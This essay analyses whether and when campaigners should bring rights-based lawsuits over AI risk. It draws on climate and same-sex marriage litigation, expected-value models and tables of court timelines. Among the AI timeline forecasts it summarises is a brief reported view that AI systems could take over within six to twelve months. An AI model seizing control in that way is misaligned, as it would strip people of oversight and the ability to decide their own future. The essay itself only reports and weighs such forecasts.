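Climate claimants' success rate in countries' highest courts has fallen since 2022. The British climate economics and policy research centre CCCEP (2022) counted nine challenges to national climate policy that had reached a country's highest court, seven of them with favourable results. By the end of 2025, Setzer and Higham counted 18 favourable results out of 49. The 2022 figure leaves out challenges to regional and local governments, so the two counts are not quite comparable. If they were, only 11 of the 40 later cases would have had favourable results. Even with that mismatch, the fall is large. One likely reason is that the best cases in the most receptive courts came early.

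If r stays at 0.1, waiting gains nothing. With L at 5 the group should file now, and with L at 40 it should not sue at all.

### If somebody else sues first

While one group waits, another may file a weak case, lose it and end the matter for everyone. If the chance of this is q, then with L at 40 and d at 1, waiting is worth 2(1 − q) − 40q. At q = 0.5 that is −19, which is still better than the −26 from filing now. Filing now is better only when q exceeds two thirds.

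The two-thirds threshold is the same for any L. When d is 1, both choices end in either a win or an adverse precedent, so only the chance of winning matters. That chance is p for a group that files now and (1 − q)r for one that waits.

Theodore Olson reasoned this way when he sued over California's ban on same-sex marriage against the advice of the established groups. *A Risky Proposal* (Talbot, 2010) reports that Olson expected some couple and lawyer to bring a federal case whatever anyone advised. He concluded, "let it be us," because he had fifteen or twenty lawyers and long experience at the Supreme Court.

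This argument works only for someone whose case is clearly better than the one they fear. In the example above, the group that files now still loses nine times out of ten. Filing first may not stop the weaker case, since its backers can sue in another court. Persuading them to hold back may be more useful, because with L at 40, each ten-point cut in q adds 4.2 to the value of waiting.

A popular legal theory can attract imitators quickly. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who helped bring the first American copyright suits over the training of generative AI after 2022, counted 142 such cases by September 2026 in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026). For a rights-based suit over AI risk, q would probably rise more slowly, because claimants stand to win little or no money, while copyright owners can win some.

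### How long a ruling takes

The table shows when a suit filed in January 2027 would end if it moved at the pace of a well-known climate case.

| Case | From filing to final ruling | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| *Neubauer*, Germany | About 1 year | Early 2028 |
| *Friends of the Irish Environment*, Ireland | Under 3 years | Late 2029 |
| Youth climate case, South Korea | Over 4 years | Mid-2031 |
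| *Urgenda*, Netherlands | 6 years | Early 2033 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, including the Swiss courts | About 7 years | Early 2034 |
| *Juliana*, United States | Almost 10 years | Late 2036 |

These cases have all finished, so they make litigation look faster than it is. *Pabai* and *Müllner* have each lasted more than five years without a final ruling. Governments also need time to comply after a final ruling, and Switzerland has yet to adopt a tougher target.

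A whole field of law can take much longer to develop. Alister Doyle traces modern climate litigation to a 1990 case in Washington, 25 years before *Urgenda*. Environmental lawyers lost that case, and two of the three judges dismissed the warning as an improbable "environmental nightmare".

### What the AI forecasts imply

Some forecasters think the important events will come before almost any of those dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

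Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Simple extrapolations of different measures gave them dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, largely agrees about the direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

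Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree that such systems would transform society at once. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

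Forecasts also change faster than lawsuits proceed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace human programmers moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one it inferred in November. A claimant who chose a filing date to fit one forecast might have to reconsider it before the government filed its defence.

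A ruling is in time if the government can act on it before the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz distinguishes that point from the arrival of a capability, so none of these milestones is exactly the court's deadline. He thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

### Putting the dates into the model

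The basic formulas need two corrections. First, a suit filed now takes time as well, so its win should count only if the ruling comes before the point of no return. Call the chance of this e. Second, an adverse precedent mainly harms later AI claims, so it costs little if those claims would have come too late anyway. Filing now is then worth epW − d(1 − p)L, and the formula for waiting stays the same. (People suing over climate change or other dangers could still suffer from the precedent, which this version ignores.)

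The next table gives three invented views about when the point of no return will come. The percentages are the chances that it comes before either ruling, between the ruling in a suit filed now and the ruling in a later suit, and after both.

| View | Before / between / after | File now or wait, L = 5 | File now or wait, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very soon | 90% / 8% / 2% | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.04 |
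| Within a few years | 50% / 40% / 10% | 4.6 or 2.7 | 1.4 or 0.2 |
| Slowly | 5% / 5% / 90% | 5.5 or 23.9 | −22.9 or 1.8 |

Urgency favours filing now only if the point of no return is much more likely to come between the two rulings than after both. It must be more than 2.1 times as likely with L at 5, and more than 2.8 times with L at 40. People who accept the shortest forecasts should expect most suits to end too late, even if filed now, and would probably do better to spend their money on something faster. Someone with Mowshowitz's views might reasonably file now in a court as quick as Germany's, but would have little reason to sue at all in a country where final rulings take six years.

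A group that gave the three views equal weight should wait. If L is 5, filing now would be worth 3.6 on average and waiting would be worth 9.0. If L is 40, filing now would be worth −7.1 and waiting 0.7. The slow view affects these averages most because a case is worth most when there is time to use the ruling. The result depends on the assumption that waiting raises the chance of winning to 0.3.

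A deliberate slowdown would also raise d. Successful lobbying for one would therefore make it more sensible to hold back a weak suit.

### What a defeat might bring

In the model, a losing claimant gets nothing but an adverse precedent. Depoorter argues in *The Upside of Losing* (2013) that lawyers should weigh the political benefits of a defeat against the harm from the precedent. His main example is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment. The ruling outraged people on both the left and the right, and within five years 43 states had changed their laws to restrict such takings, though a legal scholar he cites says some of the changes were largely symbolic.

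Several features of the case made defeat useful. The public could sympathise with particular homeowners and imagine losing their own homes. The judges said that states were free to pass stricter laws, which turned attention to legislators. Earlier rulings already favoured the city, so the homeowners had little favourable precedent to lose.

A judge who dismissed an AI claim might well say that the matter was for parliament, and campaigners could use that statement. Finding an equivalent of the homeowners would be harder, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to show the public. In the American federal courts, a constitutional claim would probably add little to the harm that *DeShaney* has already done. But few people would hear about a defeat that never reached a higher court. Depoorter warns that this may happen to a claim against firmly settled precedent, and that a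 judge may even dismiss it as frivolous.

Subtracting the value of publicity from L includes it in the model. In the basic model with L at 40, publicity from a defeat would have to be worth about 29, more than a quarter of a complete victory, for filing now to break even. A later defeat could bring publicity too, so publicity favors filing now only if it would be more useful now, for instance while legislators are debating a bill.

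Depoorter also points out that the person who brings the case and the organisation supporting it may want different things. A claimant injured by an AI system might prefer a settlement, while the organisation would gain more from a public ruling, even an unfavourable one. The lawyers need to discuss that conflict with the claimant before filing.

Lawsuits can also force the other side to disclose documents, but usually only if the claim survives the first attempts to dismiss it. In New Zealand, the companies' proposal to abolish Mike Smith's claim became public through a case that the Supreme Court had allowed to proceed. A rights-based AI suit that failed early on standing would be unlikely to produce a similar disclosure.

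### When winning does harm

W is set too high if some wins would make matters worse. Suppose one win in five does 50 points of damage and the others are worth 100 points each. The average win is then worth 70. In the basic model with L at 5, the value of filing now falls from 5.5 to 2.5, and filing now is better than waiting only if d is below about 0.14, down from 0.21.

A court could do damage by ordering the wrong measure. An order to license models above a fixed amount of training computation could keep officials busy with harmless large models while dangerous smaller ones went unlicensed. An order to assess every new version of a model before release could delay security fixes. A ban in one country might move development to another with weaker rules.

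People with other motives could also use a new right. A company could use it to demand repeated assessments of a competitor's model, and residents could use it to delay a hospital's diagnostic system. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as a case where protecting existing arrangements obstructs a benefit.

Environmental review in the United States is the usual cautionary example. The economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the cost of building a mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. The timing fits the growth of citizens' legal powers to object to projects. But rising incomes and house prices account statistically for most of the increase, so the study does not show that lawsuits alone caused it.

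Winning in court may also hurt the winner politically. Depoorter notes that a major victory can give supporters a false sense of security and motivate their opponents. Before the California marriage trial, Talbot considered whether a win would speed up a change in public opinion, as *Brown v. Board of Education* did for racial segregation, or interrupt one and leave the country divided, as *Roe v. Wade* did for abortion.

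A narrow claim reduces these dangers because it gives the judge less to order. A constitutional ruling that frontier development is unlawful would be much harder to undo than an unhelpful risk assessment, which a government can easily revise.

### Steps short of a suit

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it relies on having more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback should events take longer. A group can prepare for both possibilities by doing work that would strengthen a later suit, without yet asking a judge to rule on the state's duty.

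Suppose that p is 0.1 only because the group does not know how good its case is. It could request official documents, which have a 25% chance of supporting a case with a 40% chance of success and a 75% chance of showing that the case is hopeless. With L at 40, filing without the documents is worth −26, while getting them first and suing only if they help is worth 4, minus any losses from delay. With L at 5, filing without them is worth 5.5 and getting them first is worth 9.25, so the request is worthwhile if the chance that the delayed case still comes in time is above about 0.6.

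A group could commission an expert report on one safeguard, such as government testing of models for help with biological weapons. The report would say what would be adequate and when it should be in place. If the government ignored a convincing report, a later claimant could use that as evidence that the government knew of the problem. If the specialists found the evidence too weak, the group would learn this without risking an adverse judgment. A court may distrust a report that campaigners paid for, so the group should let the specialists publish whatever they find and include some who doubt the larger claims about AI.

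The group could start with a formal request to the government, as the Swiss women did when they asked ministers for specific measures. A refusal may give the group a decision to challenge, and the government's reasons may contain an admission as useful as the Dutch minister's letter on emissions cuts. In some countries a refusal also starts a short deadline for going to court, so the group should check for one before sending the request.

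*Interventions in other people's cases.* Olson opposed the established groups' request to join his case because he wanted a single, controlled argument. After the judge denied the request, three of the groups, including Lambda Legal, supported him with a friend-of-the-court brief in February 2010, according to *Federal Prop 8 Trial Updates* (Pizer, 2010). They could supply arguments but could not choose the witnesses or decide whether to appeal.

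An AI group could also use such a brief to correct a technical mistake, but it has to watch for suitable cases, because outsiders at the European Court of Human Rights normally have twelve weeks to ask permission to file after the Court notifies the government of a case.

A group could also keep a complaint, a willing claimant and expert witnesses ready in case of a serious accident. Some courts can then act quickly. Dutch judges, for example, can issue a provisional order within weeks in summary proceedings, and their findings do not bind the court that later hears the full case. The group could ask for one urgent measure, such as suspending a government contract for the system involved, and leave the wider question of the state's duty for a later suit.
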